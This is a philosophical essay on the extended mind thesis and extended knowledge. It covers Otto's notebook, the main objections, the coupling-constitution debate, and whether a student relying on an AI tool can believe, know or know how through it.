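Clark and Chalmers generalise from such cases to the *parity principle*: if something in the world contributes to a task in a way that we would readily count as cognitive "were it done in the head", then it is part of the cognitive process. To apply the principle, one imagines moving the outside process into the head, without changing what it does, and asks whether it would count as thinking there. A process can meet this test even if it works differently from a brain.

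One objection is that a person can rotate shapes in her mind anywhere but can press the button only at the console. Clark and Chalmers accept that this matters, but they think it shows only that an outside resource must be *reliably* available, as a slide rule is to an engineer who always has one on his belt. Brains are not always available either, since people sleep and get drunk.

### Otto and Inga

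Clark and Chalmers argue separately that beliefs need not be in the head, since someone could accept the claim about processes and still deny this. Their example involves two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York.

Inga hears about a museum exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed this even before she recalled it, just as most people believe that Paris is in France when they aren't thinking about it. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook. He writes down whatever he learns and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears about the exhibition, he reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and that the notebook entry was part of that belief.

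The most common reply is that Otto believed only that the address was *in the notebook*, and came to believe that the museum was on 53rd Street only after he looked. Clark and Chalmers think this explanation has "one step too many". Nobody says that Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. She doesn't need beliefs about her memory because she simply uses it, and Otto uses his notebook in the same way.

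They also imagine a Twin Otto, whose body and brain are exactly like Otto's but who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. Otto walks to 53rd Street and Twin Otto walks to 51st. If beliefs explain where people go, the simplest account is that the two men have different beliefs, although nothing differs inside their heads.

Clark and Chalmers argue that none of the obvious differences between Otto and Inga is deep. Otto could lose his notebook, but brain damage could also destroy Inga's memories. Otto's access to the address is slower, but someone whose memory worked slowly would still have beliefs. Otto has to see the address, but the robot in *The Terminator* also sees its memories displayed in front of its eyes, and they are still memories.

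Many people would still refuse to say that Otto believed it all along. Clark and Chalmers answer that people *ought* to use the word "believe" so that it covers Otto, even if they don't use it that way now, because the broader notion is more useful in explaining what people do. This protects them from the objection that their conclusion sounds odd, but their case then depends on whether the broader notion does explain more.

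They do not think that everything a person can look up is something she believes. Four features of Otto's case make it a clear one:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life. When it would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
2. He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
3. He accepts it automatically when he finds it.
4. He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

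Clark and Chalmers regard the first three features as crucial but are unsure about the fourth, because people may acquire some ordinary beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark later gives only three conditions. The resource must be reliably available, and the person must typically use it. She must accept the information it provides more or less automatically, trusting it about as much as a clear memory. The information must also be easy to access when she needs it.

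By these tests, Clark counts Otto's notebook and the brain implant as parts of a mind, but not a book in his home library. Looking something up on Google with a phone fails because people don't trust the results as they trust their memories. Other people don't usually count as part of someone's mind either, although Clark and Chalmers allow that one partner in a very close couple might play the notebook's role for the other. It is harder to say whether a chatbot could pass, since it composes each answer rather than just returning what its user wrote down.

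### Extended processes without extended beliefs

A cognitive process can include something outside the body even when the belief it produces does not. Suppose someone multiplies 58 by 33 on paper, writing 174, then 1,740 underneath, and adding them to get 1,914. It's fairly plausible that the paper was part of the process, because she could not have kept all those digits in mind. But once she has read the answer, she may well remember it, and her belief about the product is then as much in her head as any other.

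In *Extended Knowledge-How*, Carter and Czarnecki distinguish the claim that cognitive processes can extend into the environment from the claim that beliefs can. On the usual view, a belief is a state, and how someone reached a state is a separate question from what the state consists of. Even Otto's case can be read as supporting only the weaker claim, about processes. When he looks up the museum's address, he could be remembering through an extended process, while having no belief about the address until he reads it. Clark treats the two claims as one because he thinks of beliefs as more like processes than states, but that is an unusual view of belief.

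If knowing a fact requires believing it, part of a person's knowledge can be in a notebook only if part of her belief is. Extended cognition alone shows at most that she *acquired* the knowledge through a process that included the notebook. Carter and Czarnecki think know-how may be different if it rests on abilities rather than beliefs.

### Being coupled and being part

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark and others of the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is to conclude that an object is part of someone's thinking because it interacts closely with her. For example, the nerve cells that lead to a muscle release a chemical that makes it contract, but the cells are not part of the muscle, and releasing the chemical is not part of contracting. Rupert warns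 against a similar mistake, which is to conclude that something is part of an event because it helps explain the event. A historian needs to know about the German economy in the 1920s to understand why Germany invaded Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

They are right that this inference is invalid. It is less clear that Clark and Chalmers made it, because the parity principle depends on what the outside thing does, not only on whether it is connected to a thinker. Adams and Aizawa say that on Clark's view even a rock would become part of the memory of someone who always carried it and trusted it. But nobody can look up an address on a blank rock, so it could not do what the notebook does for Otto. Clark agrees that a notebook on its own is not a cognitive system, and adds that a single neuron isn't one either. He attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding in *Coupling,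 Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, his direct reply to Adams and Aizawa.

Adams and Aizawa also ask for a *mark of the cognitive*, an account of what makes a process cognitive. They admit that psychology has no well-established account, but they suggest two requirements that notebooks do not meet.

One condition Adams and Aizawa place on cognition is that it must involve *underived content*. The word "dog" means dogs only because English speakers use it that way, but a thought about dogs does not seem to depend on such an agreement. The words in Otto's notebook have only derived meaning. Clark replies that people can reason by picturing the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram, and that the meaning of the overlap is a convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains only how people came to have such images. Similarly, nobody would picture cars if nobody had invented them,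 but that doesn't make the meaning of a mental image of a car conventional.

Clark's other example is harder to answer. In it, Martians store pictures of printed words in their heads and read them when they need to remember something. We would surely call this memory, although the printed words have their meaning by convention. The example suggests that a thinker needs *some* underived content, but not in every part of her memory. Otto's brain could supply the underived content that his notebook lacks. A notebook, or any other tool with only derived content, would still not be a thinker by itself.

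The other requirement is that the process be of the right kind. Human memory shows regularities that a notebook does not. For example, people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, while a notebook preserves the whole list equally well. Adams and Aizawa also claim that brains can process language, recognise faces over a range of conditions and drive cars, while devices such as phones and personal computers cannot. That claim is out of date, because computers now do all three. Adams and Aizawa could still say that computers do these things differently from brains.

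Clark thinks such differences matter little, because whether something is a stored belief depends on how it guides reasoning and action. A test based on likeness to the human brain might exclude animals and intelligent aliens. But it isn't obvious how closely two things must match to play the same role. Otto and Inga match if the role is to store an address and make it available when needed, but not if it includes forgetting and distorting things as human memories do. In *Extended cognition and constitution*, Kirchhoff argues that parity arguments either reach an impasse over how finely to compare roles or risk counting far too much as part of the mind.

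### Believing the whole phone book

Rupert presses the second of these problems, which critics call *cognitive bloat*. Suppose Otto has a phone and knows how to call directory assistance, a service whose operators look up any listed number. The service is always available and easy to reach, and he believes what the operators tell him, so he seems to meet the first three of Clark and Chalmers's conditions for every number in the directory. If those conditions are enough, he already has correct beliefs about the phone numbers of thousands of strangers, which is absurd.

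The fourth condition would exclude these numbers, since Otto has never consciously accepted them. But Rupert thinks that Clark and Chalmers cannot comfortably use it. They admit that people may acquire ordinary beliefs without consciously accepting them, so it would be arbitrary to require this only of beliefs outside the head. Conscious acceptance also seems to take place inside the organism. If a notebook entry counts only because Otto once consciously approved it, the boundary of the organism matters after all, and it is more natural to say that Otto's mind *uses* the notebook. Rupert allows that a defender could accept this special role for consciousness and still hold that beliefs are partly outside the organism, but he thinks there would then be little reason to prefer the extended view to the embedded one.

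Clark and Chalmers can also use their first condition to distinguish Otto from people who use directory assistance. Otto would check his notebook before saying that he didn't know where the museum was. Most people asked for a stranger's phone number immediately say that they don't know it, even though they could call and find out. But this reply doesn't work for someone who always called the operator before admitting ignorance, and it would be odd to credit even him with thousands of beliefs about phone numbers. Rupert also objects that the condition is too strict, because people often fail to think of things that they do believe.

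One objection to extended cognition is that it would give people far too many beliefs. Carter and Czarnecki avoid this by defending only extended processes, so on their view a notebook or a phone directory need not contain any beliefs. They still need a way to decide which processes count. Otherwise, calling the operator might be a case of extended remembering.

### The same evidence, described twice

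Even if the extended view can survive these objections, there may be no reason to adopt it. Embedded and extended theorists can both describe Otto opening the notebook, reading the address and walking to 53rd Street. They seem to disagree only about where to draw the boundary of his mind. Rupert argues that if both accounts explain the evidence equally well, we should choose the embedded one because it departs less from what we already believe. Wheeler suspects that extended cognition is defensible but agrees that its supporters have the burden of proof.

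Defenders reply that the extended account is simpler because it leaves out the step about what Otto believes is in his notebook. That advantage seems small, because an embedded theorist could also leave out the step by saying that Otto opens the notebook from habit and learns the address by reading it.

Another reply is that theories that fit the same evidence can differ in other ways that matter to scientists. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended Cognition* (2019), some philosophers argue that extended cognition would make psychology more unified, elegant and fruitful. Hvorecký and Miłkowski, in *Theoretical virtues of cognitive extension*, argue that the extended approach has different theoretical virtues from its rivals and so does not merely redefine a word. Clark cites research on human-computer interaction as an early example of a science that studies minds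 and machines together.

Rupert doubts that the extended view would unify psychology in a useful way. In a conversation, each person has to keep track of what everyone has said. Someone who did this by writing it all down and flipping through the pages would be too slow to hold a normal conversation. A theory of conversation must explain why memory in the head works here and a notebook doesn't, which it can't do if it treats them as the same kind of thing. A category of "memory" broad enough to include both would explain very little. This is a good objection to the claim that notebooks and brains are generally interchangeable. It is weaker against the claim that Otto's notebook holds his belief about where the museum is, because a few seconds' delay makes no difference to where he walks.

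The dispute is unresolved. *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* describes attempts to break the stalemate with theories of what makes something a component of a mechanism. Watching the statistics student work, with or without her tool, is unlikely to show which account is right, because the two sides could agree about everything she does.

### Two-way feedback

In *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, Palermos (2013) proposes that an outside resource is part of a person's cognitive system if and only if the two continuously affect each other. This criterion is meant to answer all three objections.

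The idea comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time. Let *x* be the state of a person and *y* the state of her tool. If the tool affects her but she doesn't affect it, the equations have this form:

*dx/dt = f(x, y)* and *dy/dt = g(y)*

The tool's rate of change depends only on the tool, so a scientist could work out all of its behaviour without mentioning the person, and then treat that behaviour as an input to her. If the influence runs both ways, the second equation becomes *dy/dt = g(x, y)*. The scientist then can't work out the behaviour of either the person or the tool without the other, and Palermos argues that this gives us good reason to treat the two as one system.

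Otto passes this test. He writes entries in the notebook, the entries guide what he does, and what he does leads to new entries. Carter and Czarnecki contrast him with a man who simply obeys an outside signal at every step. The signal affects the man, but he doesn't affect it, so it isn't part of his thinking. Palermos also excludes shopping lists and directory services, and excluding directory services avoids Rupert's absurd result. The contrast between two-way and one-way influence marks a real difference between extended and embedded cognition, so the choice between them is no longer just a matter of terminology.

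But feedback is common where nobody is thinking. Foxes eat rabbits, and the number of rabbits affects how many foxes survive. Ecologists study the two populations as one system, but it isn't a cognitive one. A defender of extended cognition can reply that in Otto's case one part of the system, Otto, already thinks. Adams and Aizawa would then ask why that makes his notebook cognitive, which was their original objection. Two people arguing also affect each other continuously, but whether a pair could itself be a knower is a separate question.

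The criterion also supports a weaker conclusion than Clark and Chalmers wanted. Feedback may make Otto's *remembering* an extended process, but nothing passes between his notebook and his brain while the notebook is in his pocket. Carter and Czarnecki note that dynamical systems theory does nothing to show that his beliefs are extended.

### Tools that complement the brain

The parity principle encourages people to look for similarities between notebooks and memories, so every difference becomes an objection. John Sutton and others have taken a different approach, often called the second wave. Andrada's *Epistemic complementarity* quotes Sutton's *complementarity principle*, according to which the outer parts of a cognitive system need not copy the inner ones. Inner and outer parts can have quite different properties and jobs, as long as they work together to produce flexible thinking and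 action.

People write things down because written records usually last longer than memory traces in the brain and are easier to pass on and rearrange. When someone multiplies 58 by 33 on paper, the paper is useful because it preserves the 174 while they work out the next line. If Otto's notebook lost and distorted information as his memory does, it would be no use to him. Clark and Chalmers had made a similar point about language, which they saw as complementing what goes on in the head rather than mirroring it.

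On this approach, being part of someone's thinking is a matter of degree. Andrada explains that a highly integrated resource is part of the cognitive system, while a less integrated one is only a tool. Integration depends on the resource's properties and on its user, including what she has learned from others about using it. For example, a pencil and paper can do much more for someone who has learned long multiplication than for someone who hasn't.

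This is a good answer to the complaint that notebooks are too unlike brains. It gives weaker support for preferring the extended view to the embedded one, because an embedded theorist can agree that paper and brains do different jobs and work well together. Defenders of the extended view still have to explain why being highly integrated makes a thing part of a mind rather than just a very good tool.

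The approach also changes which users seem to be the best candidates for an extended mind. Clark's conditions require a person to accept a resource's output more or less automatically, so checking it counts against her. Andrada argues that technology may need more deliberate care than memory does because the two are different, and that a person can inspect a device while it remains part of her thinking. By Clark's conditions, the student who has trusted her AI tool for years is a much better candidate than the one who works back and forth with it and catches the patient it entered twice. If Palermos or Andrada is right, catching that mistake does not count against her and may be a sign that she and the tool are working as one system.

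## Can a tool hold what a student knows?

Suppose the student who has relied on her AI tool for years has not opened it today. It contains a note she made after a lecture two years ago: "same people measured twice, use paired t-test". She cannot state the rule from memory. If the extended mind thesis is true, she may believe the rule anyway, because the note is part of her belief. This would not settle whether she also *knows* it.

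The tool could also give her many answers she never wrote down, such as which test suits the blood-pressure data she received this morning. It is much harder to see how she could know that before asking.

### From belief to knowledge

The argument for extended knowledge starts from Clark and Chalmers's conclusion that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street before he looks it up in his notebook. His belief is true. He copied the address from a good source and keeps the notebook up to date, so the belief is also justified and not true by luck. Otto therefore knows the address even while the notebook is in his pocket. Anyone who accepts that Otto has the belief has little reason to deny that he has the knowledge, unless she thinks people must be able to find their justification by reflection alone.

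A second route to extended knowledge is through processes. Smart (2021), in *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind*, distinguishes the two routes and illustrates the difference with an example. Gustav visits a gallery wearing a headset. When he gestures at a painting, the headset photographs it, an online service returns keywords for the picture, and the headset checks the top five against a database drawn from Wikipedia. If it finds a match, it displays the title and artist. Frida has no headset but recognises the same paintings from memory. Smart suggests that if Frida knows what the paintings are, it is difficult to deny that Gustav does.

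If only the *process* extends beyond Gustav's body, he has used a tool to gain knowledge, but that doesn't imply he knew anything about the painting before he made the gesture. Likewise, the statistics student learns something when she plots the differences and sees that one patient's is extreme, but that doesn't mean she already knew it.

Smart is more interested in the first route, on which Gustav has the knowledge all along. But Gustav would then seem to know the title of every painting that the online services can identify, including thousands he has never seen. This looks a lot like the problem of Rupert's phone directory. Jens Christian Bjerring and Nikolaj Pedersen call this sort of result "restricted omniscience", meaning complete or nearly complete knowledge of a fairly narrow subject.

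### Remembering or learning again

Carter and Kallestrup, in *Extended Cognition and Propositional Memory*, propose an *epistemic parity principle*. It says that someone knows something if she comes to believe it by a process that we would readily count as giving her knowledge if it went on in the head. Inga knows the museum's address because she remembers it, and by this principle Otto should know it too. But Carter and Kallestrup see a difficulty, because Otto seems to learn the address afresh each time he reads it.

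Remembering something takes more than having once known it and believing it again now. In a 1966 example by C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, a man sees a car accident and describes it to a friend. A blow to the head then destroys his memory of it, and the friend repeats the description to him. His new belief comes from what he saw, through the friend, but he does not remember the accident.

Carter and Kallestrup add two cases. Memo once knew the names of everyone in his primary school class, but decided they were too much trouble to memorise and bought a yearbook. When he happens to open it years later, he learns the names again. Joggo forgets his password but recognises it immediately when the help desk tells him it is 1245. Joggo remembers, even though the help desk gave him the whole password, because hearing it revived something he had kept all along. Otto doesn't recognise what he reads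 in his notebook in this way, so he looks more like Memo.

Carter and Kallestrup's solution uses Sven Bernecker's idea that an unbroken series of memory traces must connect the original experience to the recall. If the notebook entry is one of Otto's beliefs, it is one of those traces and the series is unbroken. They recognise that this works only for someone who already counts the entry as a belief. They argue that we should, because otherwise Otto would know what an entry says only while reading it, and would know almost nothing at any given time. An opponent can accept this consequence, because Otto does know less than he did before his memory failed, and he carries the notebook to make up for it.

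Most epistemologists also think knowledge has to come from the knower's own abilities, and reading an address off a page does not look like an exercise of memory. Carter and Kallestrup answer by dropping the assumption that a person's abilities lie entirely within her body.

If the student reads her note about paired tests and thinks "of course, the same people", it has jogged a memory in her head, like Joggo's, and there is no need to count the note as part of her mind. If the note is no more familiar to her than someone else's would be, she is like Memo. The extended account is most attractive when she recognises nothing but has organised her work around carefully made notes that she always uses.

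### Knowing where without knowing that

Otto's beliefs may not matter as much as this dispute suggests. In *Know-wh does not reduce to know-that*, Farkas argues that Otto can know where the museum is without knowing that it is on 53rd Street. On the usual view, which Stanley and Williamson relied on in their argument about know-how, a person knows where something is only if she knows a fact that answers the question. Farkas thinks "appropriate access" to the answer is enough.

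Farkas begins with ordinary conversation. Someone asks a friend whether she knows Pierre's phone number, and the friend says yes and reaches for her phone. A man says that his lawyer knows when the last payment on his apartment is due, though the lawyer has to check the document. Such remarks are useful because they direct people to a reliable source, even if the speaker does not know the answer. Farkas suggests that if the speaker need not have the answer in mind, the knower need not either.

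Appropriate access has two parts. The first is much the same as Clark and Chalmers's trust and availability conditions. The second concerns how the information was recorded and maintained. If Otto wrote whatever he overheard in his notebook and never corrected the entries, he would not know where the museum was, even if that entry happened to be right. He needs a reliable practice of making and updating entries, and this practice has to be part of his character as a thinker.

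Farkas rejects the objection that Otto only knows how to *find out* where the museum is, because that description fits far too many people. She owns a history book, so she knows how to find out who succeeded Béla IV on the Hungarian throne, but she does not know who did. Otto is in a stronger position because he has the answer with him, wrote it down carefully, and accepts it as soon as he sees it.

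That is a real difference, but it may not amount to knowledge. "Do you know Pierre's number?" is often just a way of asking for it. Farkas compares a phone with a flat battery to a lapse of memory. But if a thief had just taken the friend's phone, she would probably say she didn't know the number, not that she knew it but couldn't get at it.

Farkas thinks the best real cases involve orderly databases, such as phone contacts, whose users understand the information and how it answers the question. The student could have something similar if she kept a table in her tool that matched each study design to a test. On Farkas's view, she might then know which test to use for two readings from the same patient before she opened the table. That would not mean she knew *why*, which task (a) also requires. A chatbot that answers questions about anything is much less like an orderly database.

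### Applying the conditions to an AI tool

The student's tool largely meets the availability criterion. She has it on her phone and rarely makes a statistical decision without it. It depends on a network and on a company that can withdraw it or change the model, but Otto could also lose his notebook. Farkas would require only that the resource be available when its user needs the knowledge, as a lawyer needs her files at work.

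Access is also easy, since typing a question takes a few seconds. But the answer depends on what the student types. If the student forgets to mention that both readings come from the same patients, the tool may recommend a two-sample test. Otto has to find the right page, but the entry is the same however he phrases his question to himself. A saved note therefore meets this condition more fully than an answer the tool has yet to generate.

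The next condition is that she accept the information automatically. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that nobody should accept a language model's output this way, and concludes that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". It prefers José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's idea of an "AI extender", a tool that can extend someone's abilities even if she does not accept its output automatically. Such tools carry risks that a notebook does not. Users may lose the ability that the tool extends, become dependent on the tool, or be manipulated through it.

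But Clark and Chalmers's condition concerns whether people do trust a source, not whether they should, so a student who has trusted her tool for years meets it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to argue from extended belief to extended knowledge, because trusting a fallible source without question is usually a fault in someone who wants to know things. Otto avoids the problem because he was careful when he wrote the address down, so he has less need to check it later.

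This gives some reason to keep the fourth condition, which Clark and Chalmers were unsure about: the person must have consciously accepted the information in the past. Unlike the student's own notes, a newly generated answer cannot meet this condition. Farkas considers relaxing it for a clerk at a shopping mall's information desk who reads out locations from a directory she may never have looked through. But somebody has presumably checked that directory, whereas nobody has checked an answer that a model produced a second ago.

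### Does the tool have to go unnoticed?

Accepting a tool's answer automatically is easy to confuse with not noticing the tool. Clark describes Otto's notebook as "transparent equipment", which Otto uses without thinking about it, just as Inga uses her memory. Someone struggling with unfamiliar software, by contrast, has to think about the software as well as the task. Richard Heersmink distinguishes two kinds of transparency: operating a tool without thinking about how, and understanding the information in it without effort.

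Clark once treated this kind of experience as only a clue that a tool had become part of someone's mind. In *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition*, Andrada reads his more recent work as making a stronger claim, that a tool can't be part of someone's mind if they consciously encounter it. She argues that the experience is unreliable even as a clue. Skilled people often pay attention to what they are doing. Barbara Montero describes a classical guitarist who thinks about his movements while performing and plays well because of it. Attention also doesn't always feel like effort, for example when someone is absorbed in a game. Otto has to read and interpret his notebook, which he could hardly do without noticing it.

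Andrada also doubts that thinking with a tool should feel like thinking without one. Communication through a speech-generating device is 15 to 25 times slower than natural speech, so people who use one experience conversation very differently from other people. It would be a mistake to judge what the device does for them by whether using it feels like ordinary speaking.

Her argument is convincing about attention, but reading an answer attentively is different from deciding whether to believe it. The guitarist can watch his fingers without wondering whether to trust them. Similarly, the student might read her old note with great care and still be retrieving something she already believed. If she instead accepts the tool's answer only after comparing it with her textbook, it is more natural to say that she made up her mind then. The tool may well have been part of her reasoning, but it was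 not holding a belief for her.

### Answers that nobody stored

When the student asks about this morning's data, the tool has no stored sentence about her 20 patients to look up. That alone does not show that she lacked a belief, because human memories are probably not stored as sentences either, and people partly reconstruct what they remember. The bigger problem is that the data are new. Training may have left something in the model that corresponds to a general rule about paired readings, but it could not have left the fact that this data set calls for a paired test.

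Carter and Kallestrup distinguish a stored belief from a *disposition to believe*. Inga has a stored belief about the museum because her memory preserves the address. Someone who has never compared 84 with 17.5 is only disposed to believe that 84 is greater, and forms the belief when she first considers the question. Before the student asks the tool a question, she is at most disposed to believe whatever it would answer. If that were enough for belief, she would already believe the answer to every question she could ask it, which is even less plausible than believing the whole phone directory.

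It is also unclear which answer she would already believe. Suppose the tool would recommend the paired test nine times out of ten and the two-sample test the other time, and she would accept either. She surely does not believe both in advance. If she believes the likelier answer, then one time in ten she would ask the tool about something she already believed and come away believing the other answer. If the company updated the model overnight, her belief might change without her knowing. Otto's entry, in contrast, stays the same until someone alters it.

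Even after the student has asked the tool, the possibility of a wrong answer can keep her from knowing. Under Sosa's safety condition, she knows only if she could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way. In a talk at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Nikolaj Pedersen argued that many true beliefs based on AI fail this test. His evidence comes from image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after pixel changes that no human could see. How far this applies to a language model depends on the question. If the tool almost never gets a standard question wrong, her belief may be safe enough, but in the nine-out-of-ten case she was lucky to get the right answer.

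Some tools combine storage with generation by searching a collection of texts and composing an answer from what they find. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe such a system, Digital Andy, which answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of his publications, about 980,000 words, into short passages and converted each passage into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. An app converts each user's question in the same way, finds the closest passages, and sends them with the question to a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. When asked "Who is Otto?", the model described the man with the notebook if it had the passages, but explained that the name is Germanic if it did not.

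Smart and colleagues mainly ask whether the *model's* memory extends into the database, not whether a user's mind extends into the model. They consider two objections. The first is that the database may be redundant. When the search was switched off and the model was instructed to impersonate Clark, it still identified Otto correctly, so it must have picked up something about him in training. They do not think this settles the matter. Inga could look up an address in a notebook even though she also remembered it, and the notebook would guide her just as Otto's guides him. What matters is whether the model uses the passages it retrieves, and its answers suggest that it does.

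The second objection is that the app starts the search and the model only receives the results. Otto, in contrast, opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum. Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, although the three disagree about how much this objection matters. The objection does not apply to newer models that can start a search themselves.

Neither objection counts against the student. She starts the search herself, and her notes could be part of her memory even if she half remembers the rule. A tool that searches her own notes is therefore the closest thing here to Otto's notebook. But the model composes its answer from the notes and may add material or misstate them. At most, she already believed what the answer takes from her notes, and the rest is new to her.

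Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) takes the broader view that it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that include non-biological resources. He thinks recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. He may be right about how people think, but a student can think with a tool without believing what she has yet to learn from it.

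### Being told by a machine

A simpler account of the question about this morning's data is that the student does not know the answer until she asks. Once the tool gives her the answer and she believes it, she knows it herself, as she would if her instructor had told her. Philosophers call this source of knowledge *testimony*. On this account, even the student who copies may know that the paired test is right, and she still knows it after she closes her laptop if she remembers it.

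The two accounts differ about someone who has looked up the same rule fifty times and forgotten it each time. She may have known the rule throughout if her tool is part of her mind, but she has learned it fifty times if the tool is a source of testimony. The second description is probably closer to what she would say herself, and it does not require deciding where her mind ends.

It does require that people can learn from what a machine tells them, and most theories of testimony leave machines out. Freiman (2024) gives three reasons in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*. Testifiers are supposed to intend to convey something, which is why Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony". They are also supposed to be responsible for what they say, and Sanford Goldberg points out that when a computer gives false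 information, people blame its programmer or their own use of it, not the computer. Finally, testimony seems to involve a kind of trust that can be betrayed, and on Annette Baier's account an artifact cannot betray anyone's trust.

Freiman proposes a separate category of "AI-testimony" for cases in which a machine's output states something, no other human is directly involved in generating or delivering it, and it seems to the hearer much like what a person would say. The student's situation fits this category reasonably well, but neither calling the output AI-testimony nor denying that machines can testify settles whether she gains knowledge from it. Fricker accepts that a traveller who discovers that an announcement is automated may still have good grounds for believing it. People also learn the temperature from thermometers, though a thermometer reading isn't testimony.

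A student is entitled to believe a tool's answer for a different reason than she is entitled to believe an instructor's. An instructor takes some responsibility for what he tells her, and she can reasonably rely on that. A tool takes none, so her entitlement depends more on its reliability. It must be reliable about questions of this kind, not just right this time. Philosophers disagree about whether she also needs a good reason to think that it is reliable. If she does, a student who has never checked the tool's answers against anything else may not know the answer, even if her belief is true and the tool is reliable.

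At the UC Irvine conference, John Greco described several ways to understand how people gain knowledge from generative AI. The tool might be an instrument, an agent in its own right, part of an extended agent, or a member of a group. He suggested that different models may suit different technologies. The instrument model assumes the least in the student's case, because it does not require the tool to intend or believe anything.

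Ted Mark suggested instead, at UC Irvine, that a language model reports what some expert would say. On his account, the student is justified in believing a claim if the expert is an authority on the subject and has asserted the claim, the model reliably reports what the expert asserted, and she is justified in believing that it does. This works well for the rule about paired readings, which many statisticians have stated, but less well for her own data, because no statistician has said anything about these 20 patients. She must either see for herself that the rule covers them or rely on the model for that judgment, which no expert has made.

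## Can an ability that depends on a tool be know-how?

Once the student has read in the tool's output that her data require a paired test, she may know this as well as anyone does. Task (b) requires more, because she has to carry out the analysis and defend it. She can produce a good analysis of almost any data set in the course with the tool open, but she may not get past the first plot without it. So does she know how to analyse data?

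### Beliefs or abilities

Carter and Czarnecki think the answer depends on which general account of know-how is right. If intellectualists are right, know-how is knowledge of a fact. Knowing a fact normally involves believing it, so know-how can then extend beyond the body only if the extended mind thesis is true, and extended cognition alone is not enough. They expect little from this route because they doubt that the extended mind thesis can survive objections like Rupert's phone directory.

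The step from knowledge to belief can be disputed, since some philosophers deny that knowing something requires believing it. Williamson, who defended intellectualism with Stanley, denies that belief is a component of knowledge. But neither position gives a reason to think that knowledge can be in a notebook.

Carter and Andrada (2024), in *Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension*, try to show that know-how can depend on a tool. Inga memorises the map and drives from New York to Los Angeles. Otto makes the same trip using the route in his notebook. Both seem to be driving to Los Angeles intentionally, and most philosophers in the debate accept that doing something intentionally requires knowing how to do it. So Otto knows how to get there, although the relevant fact about the route isn't in his head. An intellectualist can reply that Otto does have a suitable fact in his head,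 namely that following his notebook is a way to get to Los Angeles. But then he is in the same position as Chris with her kytoon website, and in both cases it's unclear whether following instructions is the right sort of "way".

On the anti-intellectualist view, a person knows how to do something because of her abilities. She may need beliefs too. A pilot must believe that planes travel through the air to know how to fly one to Paris, but that belief isn't why she knows how. At first Carter and Czarnecki see no way for know-how to be extended on this view either. They reason that extended cognition is about processes, whereas know-how is a state that a person is in even when she is asleep. The extended mind thesis does allow for extended beliefs, but anti-intellectualists don't think a person knows how to do something because of her beliefs.

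Carter and Czarnecki's solution is that an ability is also a state, and it has a physical basis. A pianist can play because of how her brain, nerves and hands are arranged, much as a glass is fragile because of how its molecules hold together. They propose that the basis of an ability can be only partly biological. If know-how rests on such an ability, it extends beyond the body without requiring any belief to do so.

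They then adapt Clark and Chalmers's parity principle to know-how. With φ again standing for any action, it comes to this:

*If S has the ability to φ, and S would know how to φ if that ability had a biological basis, then S knows how to φ.*

### A cash machine, a painter and a decorator

Inga knows how to withdraw money from a cash machine. She finds one, puts in her card, remembers her PIN and types it. Otto does the same, except that he reads his PIN from a notebook. If the PIN were stored in his brain instead, nobody would deny that he knew how to use the machine. So, by the principle, he knows how to use it. It doesn't matter whether he believed anything about his PIN before he opened the notebook.

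Otto does seem to know how to use a cash machine, but the notebook may not be the reason. He can recognise one and knows what a PIN is for. Someone who borrows a friend's card and has to ask for the PIN also knows how to use a cash machine, and lacks only a piece of information. Carter and Czarnecki answer that without the notebook Otto would have only a partial ability and couldn't use the machine. That is true, but the pianist who lost her arms can't play either, and most people hesitate to say that she has forgotten how.

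Their other example is better. Anna knows how to paint landscapes. Jens is just like her as a painter, except that he has red-green colour blindness and wears glasses with software that identifies reds and greens. The glasses let him match the colours on his palette to those in the landscape. Carter and Czarnecki conclude that Jens knows how to paint a landscape because of an ability that depends partly on his glasses. Without them, he could still paint, but not with Anna's command of colour. Nobody could replace the glasses by telling Jens one fact, the way they could help Otto by telling him his PIN. Jens relies on the glasses and responds to what they show him the whole time he is painting.

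The "Eyeborg" is a real device that resembles these glasses. It turns colours into sounds, and Neil Harbisson, who is colour-blind, has used one fixed to his skull for decades. Carter and Andrada imagine three people who each decorate a museum in beautifully coordinated colours. Amy has normal vision, Neil uses his Eyeborg, and Charles, who is colour-blind and has no device, picks colours at random. Charles was just lucky, but Neil seems to have coordinated the colours as intentionally as Amy did. If so, he knows how to do it, even though he could not have done it without the device.

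An opponent could say that the Eyeborg is part of Neil's circumstances, like a tennis player's racquet, and that the skill is in his body. Carter and Andrada reply by comparing Neil with a man who would be bad at identifying colours even with an Eyeborg. If neither man has the device, Neil still seems to have a skill that the other man lacks, just as a pilot at home still knows how to land an aircraft. Carter and Andrada think the best explanation is that Neil's skill rests partly on the Eyeborg. But the comparison seems to support the opponent, because without the device the only difference between the two men is in Neil's brain, which has learned to interpret the Eyeborg's sounds.

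Carter and Andrada also compare the Eyeborg to a cochlear implant. If someone has had an implant since birth, it would be odd to deny that it is part of the basis of her ability to recognise sounds. This is a stronger argument, although they grant that an opponent could still coherently hold that the skill is in the brain.

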